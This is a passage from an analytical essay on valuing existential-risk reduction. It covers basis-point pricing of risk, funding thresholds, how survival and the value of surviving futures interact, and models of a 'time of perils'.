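or 0.1 basis points of the best feasible future. Dividing by the current total gives 0.00001 ÷ 0.08 = 0.000125, or 1.25 basis points of current expected value. Raising F by one basis point instead gains 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008. That is 0.8 basis points of the best feasible future, or 10 of current expected value.

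| Change of one basis point | Gain in basis points of the best feasible future | Gain in basis points of current expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower existential risk | F = 0.1 | 1 ÷ S = 1.25 |
| Higher value given survival | S = 0.8 | 1 ÷ F = 10 |

The formulas in the table assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

The choice of unit can hide or magnify a disagreement about F. Over MacAskill's range for F, reducing risk by a basis point is worth between 0.01 and 0.5 basis points of the best feasible future. In basis points of current expected value, it is worth 1 ÷ S whatever F is, which is between 1.01 and 1.54 over his range for S. The pattern reverses for improvements to surviving futures, where a basis point of F is worth between 0.65 and 0.99 basis points of the best feasible future, but between 2 and 100 basis points of current expected value. People who disagree about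 F will therefore find it easier to discuss risk in terms of current expected value, and better futures in terms of the best feasible future.

Current expected value is also an awkward baseline. As it rises, the same absolute gain equals fewer basis points. Gains can exceed 10,000 basis points. For example, making every surviving future ideal would add 0.72 to the current 0.08, a gain of 90,000 basis points. If the future's expected value were zero, the unit would be undefined.

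### What people would pay for a basis point of risk

The unit came into use as a way to set prices. When Linch Zhang asked effective altruists his 2021 question, he also gave a tentative answer. He was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate of the reduction was resilient, and leaned towards paying about $300 million if the opportunity couldn't wait. At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work but favoured research and seed funding. Far above $10 billion, he was against funding the work.

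A price like this can quickly rule out whole areas of work. Zhang used Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe this century is about one in a million, or 0.01 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk entirely would be worth only $1 million. A project that removed a tenth of the risk for $100,000 would just meet the price.

Zhang got his figures partly by working backwards from an unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. *.01% Fund* then proposed a new funding agency for projects that could each avert at least one basis point of risk if everything went well, at a price of $100 million to $1 billion, counting people's time as well as money. In September 2022 Zhang added that the range was off-the-cuff and not at all robust. He had come to see more reasons to raise the price than to lower it,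 but he also thought that overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending. He worried that other people would base large decisions on his numbers.

SoGive, which recommends charities to donors, tried to turn such guesses into a standard in *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*. It started with the number of beings that extinction would prevent from living, which it put at between 8 × 10⁹ and 5 × 10⁵⁵. One basis point of that is between 8 × 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives. At £5,000 per life, SoGive's benchmark for saving a life today, a basis point would be worth between £4 billion and £2.5 × 10⁵⁵. The upper figure is no help to a donor because it far exceeds all the money in the world, which SoGive puts at between £10¹³ and £10¹⁴.

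SoGive therefore turned to the answers that Zhang and others had collected. Zach Stein-Perlman's answer ranged from $25 million to $100 million, and he said he would be sad to spend $100 million on one basis point. Simon Skade gave $154 million. SoGive took the median of the central answers, $1 billion, and tentatively proposed the equivalent, £750 million, as its standard. Most of the answers were well below the £4 billion that SoGive had calculated for people alive today. SoGive guessed that people had lowered their figures to allow for uncertainty without saying so.

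A simpler explanation is that a price per basis point can answer several different questions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) separates three of them. The first is how much the lives saved are worth to us, which could be $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of life. The second is how much we should pay if we are as willing to save lives this way as through global health charities, which can save a life for about $5,000. The third is how cheaply the best available projects can reduce existential risk. SoGive's calculation from lives answers the second question, while many of the people who replied to Zhang seem to have been thinking about the projects they could fund.

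NunoSempere illustrates the difference with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair gave him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value through better mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but doing so would be a mistake when excellent headphones cost less than $500. He suspects that the same confusion has led people to overvalue longtermist projects. For example, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. That estimate appears to have been a bar for beating global health work, and someone could accept it and still expect to find much cheaper ways to reduce existential risk.

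He proposes three benchmarks for choosing among projects that reduce existential risk. The most demanding is the price per basis point at which the money available for such work would remove all the risk. He puts the money at $3–15 billion and the risk at 7–30%. For example, $9 billion divided by a 17% risk is about $5.3 million per basis point. A donor should enthusiastically fund anything cheaper than this benchmark.

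The most lenient benchmark is a hypothetical, vast version of the Manhattan Project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This would cost roughly $30 trillion for 10,000 basis points, or $3 billion per basis point, and NunoSempere would reject any project above that price. He grants that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly imply a limit for a small donor, but he still treats a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

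The third benchmark is the cost of technical AI safety research, which he considers reasonably easy to expand. He supposes that the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 members who have worked for three to seven years on average, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that it has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

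| Benchmark (NunoSempere) | Mean price per basis point of risk | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| All available money removes all the risk | $5.4 million | $4.2 million |
| Technical AI safety research | $93.8 billion | $26.7 million |
| A vast mobilisation of humanity | $6.6 billion | $3.2 billion |

He published these figures in July 2026 but wrote them several years earlier, so they aren't current prices. The most demanding benchmark would double if the available money doubled and the risk stayed the same.

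One reader asked SoGive why a donor needs a threshold, rather than funding the most cost-effective projects first until the money runs out. SoGive answered that if every current project is worse than the threshold, the donor can save the money for a better one. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but choosing one requires a forecast of future opportunities, which a survey of what people would pay doesn't provide.

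These prices imply how much to pay for work on surviving futures. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, someone who would pay $100 million to avert one basis point of risk is paying $1 billion per basis point of the best feasible future. To be consistent, they should pay up to $800 million to raise F by one basis point. The full range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk becomes $1 billion to $10 billion per basis point of the best feasible future.

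Even this conversion depends on the definition of catastrophe. Under Zhang's definition, the earlier example with three possible outcomes for this century had an F of 0.55 and an average value after catastrophe of 0.042. Reducing risk by one basis point was therefore worth 0.55 − 0.042, or about 0.51 basis points of the best feasible future. At $100 million per basis point of risk reduction, the price is about $200 million per basis point of the best feasible future, a fifth of the figure above.

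### Absolute and proportional gains

The proposed fund would have paid for absolute reductions in risk. In the discussion of *.01% Fund*, one participant argued for measuring the proportional increase in the probability of survival instead. Suppose a project removes a 1% risk that is independent of all others. If there are no other risks, the probability of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. If the other risks total 99%, it rises from 0.99% (0.99 × 0.01) to 1%, a gain of one basis point. The proportional increase is about 1% in both cases.

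The difference matters when people with different expectations share one price. Suppose a pessimist puts S at 0.1 and an optimist puts it at 0.9, and they agree that a project would remove an independent 1% risk. The project averts about 10 basis points by the pessimist's estimate and about 91 by the optimist's. At $100 million per basis point, the pessimist would pay up to about $1 billion and the optimist up to about $9.1 billion. Zhang replied that the argument seemed reasonable. He had chosen absolute basis points partly for simplicity and partly for easier comparison with funders such as Open Philanthropy.

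When one person compares projects from the same starting point, the two measures give the same ranking, because converting from one to the other divides every gain by the same S. Absolute gains also reflect expected value correctly. If survival is unlikely, removing one danger among many adds less expected value, since something else will probably destroy the future anyway. But it is a mistake to give the pessimist and the optimist the same price per basis point. If every available project removes some independent risk, the pessimist's money buys a ninth as many basis points on any of them. A pessimist with the same budget should therefore accept a price nine times as high, and would then fund the same projects as the optimist.

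If the value of surviving futures (F) stays the same and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, a 1% relative increase in the chance of survival (S) raises S × F by 1%, which is 100 basis points of current expected value.

The proportional gain isn't always the more stable measure. Suppose two mutually exclusive catastrophes have probabilities of 98% and 1%, and a project turns every case of the less likely one into survival. The chance of survival doubles, from 1% to 2%. If the 1% catastrophe were the only danger, the same project would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a proportional gain of about 1%. The absolute gain is 100 basis points in both cases. Proportional gains are therefore easier to compare between people when risks are independent, and absolute gains are easier to compare when risks are mutually exclusive.

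### How large a grand challenge is

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call developments "grand challenges" if they force the world to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Their examples include AI takeover, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space and the arrival of digital beings that deserve moral consideration. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts an event as a grand challenge only if the decisions surrounding it alter the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%.

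The threshold is 10 basis points of current expected value. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, that is 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.00008, or 0.8 basis points of the value of the best feasible future. Lowering existential risk by 8 basis points would meet the threshold, as would raising F by 1 basis point. Reading the threshold instead as a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future would make it 12.5 times as high, and existential risk would then have to fall by a full percentage point to meet it.

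A threshold of 10 basis points is low. The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* would lower expected value by about 4%, which is 40 times the threshold. Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change this century at about one in a thousand. If that risk is independent of the others, removing it would raise the chance of survival, and therefore expected value, by a relative 0.1%, or about 10 basis points. Asteroids, at one in a million, fall short of the threshold by a factor of about a thousand. The climate and asteroid figures count only effects on survival, and decisions about climate could also change what surviving futures are like.

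The threshold applies to all the decisions surrounding an event, so a single project that influences those decisions could be worth much less than the threshold. A project that averts one basis point of risk, the minimum for the proposed fund, adds only 1.25 basis points of current expected value. Eight such projects would be needed to reach the threshold.

### How basis points mislead

Many errors come from not saying what a percentage is a percentage of. NunoSempere lists a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which, by default, $8–20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. He converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but neither reading of "0.6%" gives that price. If it means 0.6 percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points, and each costs about $133–333 million. If it means 0.6% of an existing risk of, say, 20%, the reduction is only 12 basis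 points, and each costs about $670 million to $1.7 billion.

The period over which a project lowers the risk also matters. It could be this century, every century, or the whole future. In the answers that SoGive collected, NunoSempere's lower bound for a basis point was $99 billion for a single reduction spread over a century, but $16 trillion for a reduction in every year of that century.

SoGive shows how much risk per century and cumulative risk can differ. Suppose humanity could last at most another 800,000 years, or 8,000 centuries, and faces the same risk r in each century. The chance of lasting the whole time is (1 − r)⁸⁰⁰⁰. If r is one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, that chance is practically zero. To raise it to one basis point, r would have to fall to about 11 in 10,000 in every century, a reduction of 1,656 basis points. SoGive divided the value of one cumulative basis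 point by 1,656 and got about £30 billion for each basis point of risk per century.

That average is misleading because nearly all the gain comes at the end. Lowering the risk from 1,667 basis points per century to 15 gives humanity only a 0.06 basis point chance of lasting the full 800,000 years. Lowering it by another 4 basis points, to 11, raises that chance to about 1.5 basis points. A donor who paid the average price for the first thousand basis points of risk reduction would get almost nothing unless somebody later paid for the rest.

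If the present danger is temporary, which SoGive calls a time of perils, a civilisation that survives this century is very likely to survive later ones. Averting a basis point of risk now then raises the cumulative chance of survival by nearly a full basis point. If later centuries are also dangerous, the gain is smaller, in proportion to the chance of surviving them, which is the factor that MacAskill and Trammell divided out.

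The gains from reducing overlapping risks don't simply add up. During the discussion of *.01% Fund*, one participant thought that a 1% risk on top of a 99% risk should total 100%. If the risks are independent, that sum double-counts the cases in which both would have happened, and the true total is 99.01%. Removing only the 1% risk gains 1 basis point, and removing only the 99% risk gains 9,801. Removing both gains 9,901, and the interaction term is the 99 basis points by which this exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Adding the original 1% and 99% risks instead gives 10,000 basis points, which overstates the possible gain by 99.

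Some of these estimates also depend on others, so together they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be. SoGive proposed £750 million as a standard because it was the median of other people's answers, but several of those people had been replying to Zhang and had seen his range. NunoSempere mentions another set of estimates, by Thomas Kwa, that works backwards from Zhang's. SoGive said that its estimates weren't robust enough for the most important decisions. It suggested applying a threshold to whole categories of work, such as projects in Europe that reduce risk from AI, because figures for single projects would be falsely precise.

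A precise price per basis point can also hide a choice about how to average. NunoSempere's model of technical AI safety research has a median price of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $93.8 billion. The mean is so large because it includes cases in which the research hardly reduces risk, which makes the price per basis point enormous. Suppose a $10 million project is equally likely to avert 1 basis point or 0.001. The price is then either $10 million or $10 billion per basis point, with a mean of about $5 billion. But the project averts 0.5 basis points on average, so each expected basis point costs about $20 million. A donor with a fixed sum who wants to avert as much risk as possible should use the $20 million figure. NunoSempere's model averts an average of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one for every $7.4 million, so the mean price overstates the cost of the research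 by a factor of more than 10,000.

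## When the chance of survival and the value of survival are linked

A project that raises the chance of survival adds surviving futures in which civilisation would otherwise have ended. Multiplying the change in S by F gives the value of those extra futures only if they are as good, on average, as the other surviving futures. They could easily be worse, because a world that needs saving is probably more dangerous than most, and so may go badly in other ways too.

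### Which world gets saved

Trammell (2018) raised this problem in *Which World Gets Saved*, several years before he and MacAskill presented the SF model. He imagines that we are unsure whether human psychology will allow violence to keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or whether some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and keep causing world wars. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average one. Preventing a nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because nuclear war is more likely in them.

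If a peaceful future would be very good and a violent one very bad, someone could be glad that humanity will probably survive and still find the risk of nuclear war consoling, because the war would be more likely to cut short the violent future. Trammell compares the war to a fuse that turns off the lights instead of letting the house burn down with the family inside. If both futures are good but the violent one is less so, preventing nuclear war is worth less than removing an equal risk from asteroids, which threaten both futures equally.

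Preventing a catastrophe does good only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, so the value of prevention depends on what those worlds are like. This is true even if we never learn that we live in one of them.

One reader objected that human nature is too malleable for the example to work. If culture, social science or even changes to our biology can reduce violence over the coming centuries, a war narrowly avoided today is little evidence of how people will behave in the distant future. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against his example but not against the general point, since the link could depend on technology or many other things. The reader answered that most of those things, such as how well institutions work, depend on psychology and can change with it. Another reader pointed out that a nuclear war could start by accident, which would be weak evidence of a violent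 future. Trammell agreed that there might not be much difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids after all.

Some projects mostly prevent catastrophe in worlds that would go on to have good futures. Trammell's example is work to widen the range of beings people care about. This work lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it first makes people more compassionate, so the worlds it saves are ones where people have already become more compassionate.

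He left open whether our own decision to reduce risk should count as evidence about the world. Under evidential decision theory, an act's value depends partly on what the act indicates, while under causal decision theory it depends only on what the act causes. Suppose saving the world would do more harm than good, but our trying to save it is a sign that people are kind and the future will be good. Evidential decision theory could then recommend trying, but causal decision theory would not.

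### Two possible worlds

MacAskill illustrates the problem with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 0.19. In the badly run state, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 0.01. The overall risk is 20%, and the two values average 0.10.

Now suppose that a catastrophe would have happened but for our intervention. By Bayes' rule, the probability that we are in the badly-run state is

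(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 ÷ 0.20 = 0.95

The expected value of the rescued future is therefore 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019. MacAskill compares this with 0.10 and concludes that raising S by a percentage point is worth about a fifth as much as it first appeared.

The comparison should be with a slightly higher number. F is the average value of the future given survival, but 0.10 is the average over the two states before we take survival into account. Civilisation survives more often in the well-run state, so that state makes up 0.49 ÷ 0.80, or about 61%, of surviving worlds. The correct figures are

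expected value = 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01 = 0.0962

F = 0.0962 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.120

Multiplying 0.80 by 0.10 gives only 0.08. The missing 0.0162 is the covariance, which measures how much the chance of survival and the value of survival rise and fall together. In each state, the chance of survival differs from its average by 0.18 and the value differs from its average by 0.09 in the same direction, and 0.18 × 0.09 = 0.0162. The formula S × F still holds if F is 0.120. A rescued future is then worth about 6.3 times less than an average surviving one, rather than five times less.

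The size of the discount depends on how the project works. MacAskill's calculation fits a project that prevents the same share of catastrophes in both states, so that nearly all of the worlds it saves are badly run. Other projects would save a different mixture:

| What the project does | Average value of the futures it adds |
|---|---|
| Prevents the same share of catastrophes in both states | 0.019 |
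| Prevents half of the catastrophes in the well-run state and a twentieth in the badly-run state | 0.072 |
| Lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in both states | 0.100 |
| Removes a separate danger, such as an asteroid, that is equally likely in both states | 0.120 |

The asteroid project gets the full 0.120 because the worlds it saves must still survive all the other dangers, and well-run worlds do so more often. An international safety agreement might belong in the second row if badly run worlds rarely keep such agreements. We therefore need to know in which worlds a project would succeed, as well as where the danger is.

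Saving mostly bad worlds also lowers F, even if it makes no individual future worse. Suppose a project removes a twentieth of the risk in each state, raising S from 0.80 to 0.81. Expected value rises from 0.0962 to 0.09639, so F falls from 0.12025 to 0.119. If we count the change in survival first, the existential impact is 0.01 × 0.12025 = 0.0012 and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × (0.119 − 0.12025) = −0.0010. The total gain is 0.00019. Counting only the existential impact would overstate the benefit by a factor of 6.3.

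The rescued future could be worse than extinction even when survival is good on average. MacAskill thinks this is plausible on some moral views, because worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering. In his example, the rescued future is worth zero if survival in the badly-run state is worth −0.01. If survival in that state is worth −0.05, the rescued future is worth −0.038, although F is still about +0.097. Preventing the same share of catastrophes in both states would then do harm, even though deflecting an asteroid would do good.

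MacAskill sees no strong argument for a matching discount on work that raises F. But an average value of F can also hide differences between worlds. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of flourishing. This person might think that the outcome depends on what people do now, or they might be about 90% sure that humanity is effectively doomed and think that flourishing is otherwise almost guaranteed, in which case hardly anything people do will matter. On the essay's numbers, allowing for the possibility that the outcome is nearly settled makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. The same reasoning applies to survival. One of Trammell's readers suggested that alignment research matters most if alignment is neither too hard nor too easy.

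### Dangers that come with higher stakes

Some causes of danger could also make the future more valuable. MacAskill's example is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computation. If algorithms far more efficient than today's are possible, AI could become dangerous sooner, leaving less time to prevent a takeover. A surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Preventing an AI takeover would then tend to save worlds with more valuable futures.

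Another pair of equally likely states illustrates this. If efficient algorithms are possible, the risk is 30% and a surviving future is worth 0.15. If they aren't, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 0.05. S is again 0.80. Three quarters of the averted catastrophes would be in the first state, so a rescued future is worth 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125 on average. F, the average value of a surviving future, is (0.5 × 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.05) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.094. The covariance between survival and value is −0.005, and a rescued future is worth about a third more than an average surviving one.

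The calculation has to use the same value scale in both states. If we gave the best feasible future a value of 1 separately in each state, the extra value from efficient algorithms would disappear. MacAskill makes the same point about his own example, where he keeps the value of the best feasible future fixed when he conditions on a rescue.

He thinks the argument from badly-run worlds is stronger, since it is unclear how closely algorithmic efficiency is tied to either danger or value, but he admits this is debatable. The two effects could also coexist, because efficient algorithms could make the future more valuable in well-run worlds while poor government wastes the extra value in others. Without evidence about the strength of each link, a discount of 6.3 is only illustrative and shouldn't be applied to actual safety projects.

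### If later centuries are dangerous too

A rescued civilisation might also die out sooner. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, examines this with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction in each century is r, and nothing has value after extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

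V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. We would get one guaranteed century, worth v, followed by the same uncertain prospect as before, worth V. The total would rise from V to v + V, so the gain would be v whatever r is. Removing half of this century's risk would gain half as much, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

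Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In his model, higher risk makes catastrophe more likely but also shortens the future, and the two effects cancel. If we measure absolute reductions instead, higher risk makes prevention less valuable. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 ÷ r centuries, which is 0.5 centuries if the risk is 2% but only 0.05 if it is 20%.

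The future might also become more valuable over time, for example because the population grows or settles other planets. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the nth century be n, n² or n³ times the value of the present one. The table shows what it is worth, in present centuries, to remove a tenth of this century's risk:

| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
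|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to n | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Proportional to n² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Proportional to n³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Faster growth makes every reduction in risk more valuable, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as the estimated risk rises. With cubic growth, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth over a million times more if the risk is 0.2% than if it is 20%.

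Reducing risk in every century helps less than one might expect. In a model without growth, permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth is worth about 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45.

Later risk shrinks the gains from work on S and work on F in the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself favour either. The comparison changes if later risk is linked to present risk. MacAskill notes that risk probably stays high in worlds where we manage to prevent a catastrophe. If his two states kept their risks of 2% and 38% for ever, a civilisation that was certain to survive this century could expect to last 50 centuries in the well-run state and about 2.6 in the badly-run one, counting this century. Rescued civilisations would last 5.0 centuries on average, compared with 31.6 for all survivors, so their futures would be shorter as well as worse.

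### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply to Thorstad is that we live in a "time of perils" that will pass. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that technological civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control that power.

To model this, Thorstad assumes a risk of r per century for N centuries, followed by a lower risk for ever. Let V_safe be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

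fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The first part is the extra value expected during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The second can be far larger, because it includes the long, safe future that humanity might now reach. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if r is 20%:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
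|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but his table and formula give 16.) Reducing risk today is therefore very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on staying alive. The other is in danger for a year, so they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

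A short dangerous period also reduces the conflict between pessimism and the value of prevention. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r equals 1/N. Removing a tenth of the risk therefore becomes more valuable as r rises to 50% per century if the danger lasts two centuries, but only up to 10% if it lasts ten, beyond which it falls. Someone who expects one or two very dangerous centuries can consistently argue that high risk makes it more important to remove a given share of it.

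Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how that would make risk many times lower. Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their governments would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. Settling space would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six, and a colony on Mars probably wouldn't be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

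Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety:

risk = δ × Cᵉ ÷ Hᵇ

Here C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and δ, e and b are constants. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts resources into safety. Under suitable conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

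Thorstad objects that technology, rather than consumption, is the main source of risk from AI and bioterrorism. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, the ability to deflect asteroids from Earth could let someone direct one towards it. Societies may also spend too little on safety, because each country would prefer others to pay for it and most of the benefits go to people who don't yet exist.

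Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by helping one authority manage every other risk. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines that possibility and lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument may need. For example, aligned AI must be able to solve the other existential risks, prevent anyone from deploying misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of people who would misuse it. The resulting future must also be good for people, animals and any digital minds that matter morally.

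If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously. Some premises may not be necessary, and the premises are probably correlated, since an AI that could solve other existential risks would also be more likely to stop misaligned AI.

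A small chance that the danger will pass can be enough to give prevention a high expected value. Suppose someone gives only a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table above, where removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, and thinks it is otherwise worth 0.1 centuries. The average is about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the danger were certain to last. Thorstad's doubts therefore reduce the value of prevention much less than they reduce the probability of a safe future. However, most of the value comes from a case with a 1% probability, and Bernard thinks people who rely on this argument must be comfortable with that. Being risk neutral means accepting this, as in Beckstead's bet on a civilisation lasting trillions of years.

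*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), also written for Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's model by counting in years instead of centuries and varying how long a reduction in risk lasts. In one example, the annual risk is 0.2229% for a century, which adds up to 20% over that century, and 0.01% after that, with the universe ending after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years raises the expected length of the future by 28.6 years, from about 5,117 to 5,145.

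His *Technical Report* compares 20 scenarios, which combine four paths for risk with five for the growth of value. If risk and value stay constant, removing one ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years is worth about four hours of today's world. If risk falls after a time of perils, the same reduction is worth about three days, and if value also grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 55,000 years. Within the time-of-perils scenario, the assumption about growth therefore changes the result by a factor of about six million (the report's text gives 11 million, but its table supports the lower figure).

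Muñoz Morán also considers a second dangerous period later, such as an encounter with hostile aliens. With his default settings, adding this period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 18%. So a later danger needn't undermine the case for reducing risk now if humanity has a good chance of surviving it and a long safe period follows.

How long the protection lasts matters more. If there is a time of perils and value doesn't grow, extending the protection from five to 50 years makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 years only roughly doubles its value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing later.

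The value of prevention is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts forever. This result depends on the risk never falling to zero and on value not growing exponentially without limit, so it doesn't answer Wilkinson's argument that the expected value of the future may be undefined.

### When survival is unlikely

A pessimist might put the chance of survival (S) at 0.01. If the value of surviving futures (F) is 0.1, the future is worth 0.001. Raising S by 0.01 would add 0.001, while raising F by 0.01 would add only 0.0001. Work on F could still be the better choice if it is much easier, since doubling F doubles the total however small S is. But surviving futures are harder to improve when survival is unlikely.

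If survival is likely, most surviving worlds develop roughly as people expect. If it is unlikely, something surprising has probably happened in the worlds that survive. A small group may have used AI to seize power, terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation may have collapsed before anyone built a superintelligence. Forecasts based on today's economy and politics are a poor guide to such worlds. MacAskill estimated that F is about 0.1 while expecting civilisation to survive, so a pessimist can't simply adopt his estimate.

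Assuming survival can change how plausible a moral view is. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that human minds are special in a way machines can't easily copy. The chance of survival is 40% if they are, because superintelligence is then harder to build, and 5% if they aren't. Suppose also that we would give a 20% chance to animals mattering as much as humans if human minds are special, and 80% otherwise. Our overall credence that animals matter as much is 50%, but it drops to about 27% given survival, because human minds are special in most surviving worlds. Someone who wants to improve surviving futures for animals should use the lower figure.

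Surviving worlds may also differ so much that a project helps in some and does harm in others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that governments behave as expected, in which case humanity is doomed. There is a 5% chance that they behave much more wisely, and humanity then survives 30% of the time. In the remaining 5% of cases they behave much more recklessly, perhaps starting a war that halts AI development, and humanity survives 10% of the time. A project that moves power from AI companies to governments raises the value of surviving futures by 0.02 if governments are wise and lowers it by 0.04 if they are reckless. Three quarters of the surviving worlds have wise governments, so the project raises F by 0.005. If humanity survived 20% of the time under reckless governments instead of 10%, the project would lower F by 0.004. Hardly anyone could estimate these chances well enough to know whether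 to support the project.

The event that saves humanity may also undo earlier work. Someone might spend years improving the rules for AI companies, only for a war to destroy both the companies and the government that enforced the rules.

These problems are smaller if survival depends on something narrow. Suppose one training run has a 1% chance of producing a safe AI because of its random starting weights, and survival depends on that AI being safe. The surviving worlds are then ordinary apart from one piece of luck, and earlier work on laws and institutions would still matter in them. Pessimists can't rely on this reply if they expect most training runs to fail for deeper reasons, or think only a large political change could save humanity.

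Upheaval can also create opportunities, because people who have to rebuild institutions after a disaster may adopt proposals that already exist. The result may be hard to change later, like the US Constitution in Beckstead's example. Published ideas are more likely to survive a war or a change of government than a particular regulation is. A pessimist could also prepare for a specific way of surviving. If humanity is most likely to survive through an international ban on superintelligence, they could work on who would control the ban, how it could end and what would stop its enforcers from keeping power. This work would be wasted if humanity survived in some other way, but the pessimist wouldn't have to predict an average over many strange worlds.

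## The same split for people alive today, in dollars and years of life

Someone who cares only about people already alive can split the stakes of AI in the same way, though the best feasible future is of little use to them as a benchmark. The survival factor becomes the chance that a person lives through the arrival of advanced AI, and the value factor becomes the length or quality of that person's life afterwards. Death counts as zero, so the two factors still multiply.

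This chance of survival is an ordinary chance of not dying, so it can differ greatly from S, which depends on how much of the whole future's value is left.

### Forty years or sixty

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI. With it, they have a 90% chance of living another 60 years and a 10% chance of dying immediately. Their remaining life expectancy with AI is 0.9 × 60 = 54 years, which is 14 years more than without it.

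We can compare each outcome with the 40 years people would otherwise have had. A 90% chance of 20 extra years is an expected gain of 18 years, and a 10% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 4, which leaves a net gain of 14. We can also start by assuming that AI is perfectly safe, so that everyone gains 20 years, and then subtract the deaths. On this count, anyone who dies loses 60 years, the original 40 plus the extra 20. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 6 years, which again leaves 14.

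Combining the 18 from one accounting with the 6 from the other gives 12, which is 2 years too low. The 18 counts extra years only for survivors, so it already leaves out the 2 years (10% of 20) lost to deaths, and the 6 subtracts them again. This is the same double counting of the interaction term as before, now for a single life. The opposite mixture, 20 less 4, gives 16, which is too high because it counts the 20 extra years even for people who die.

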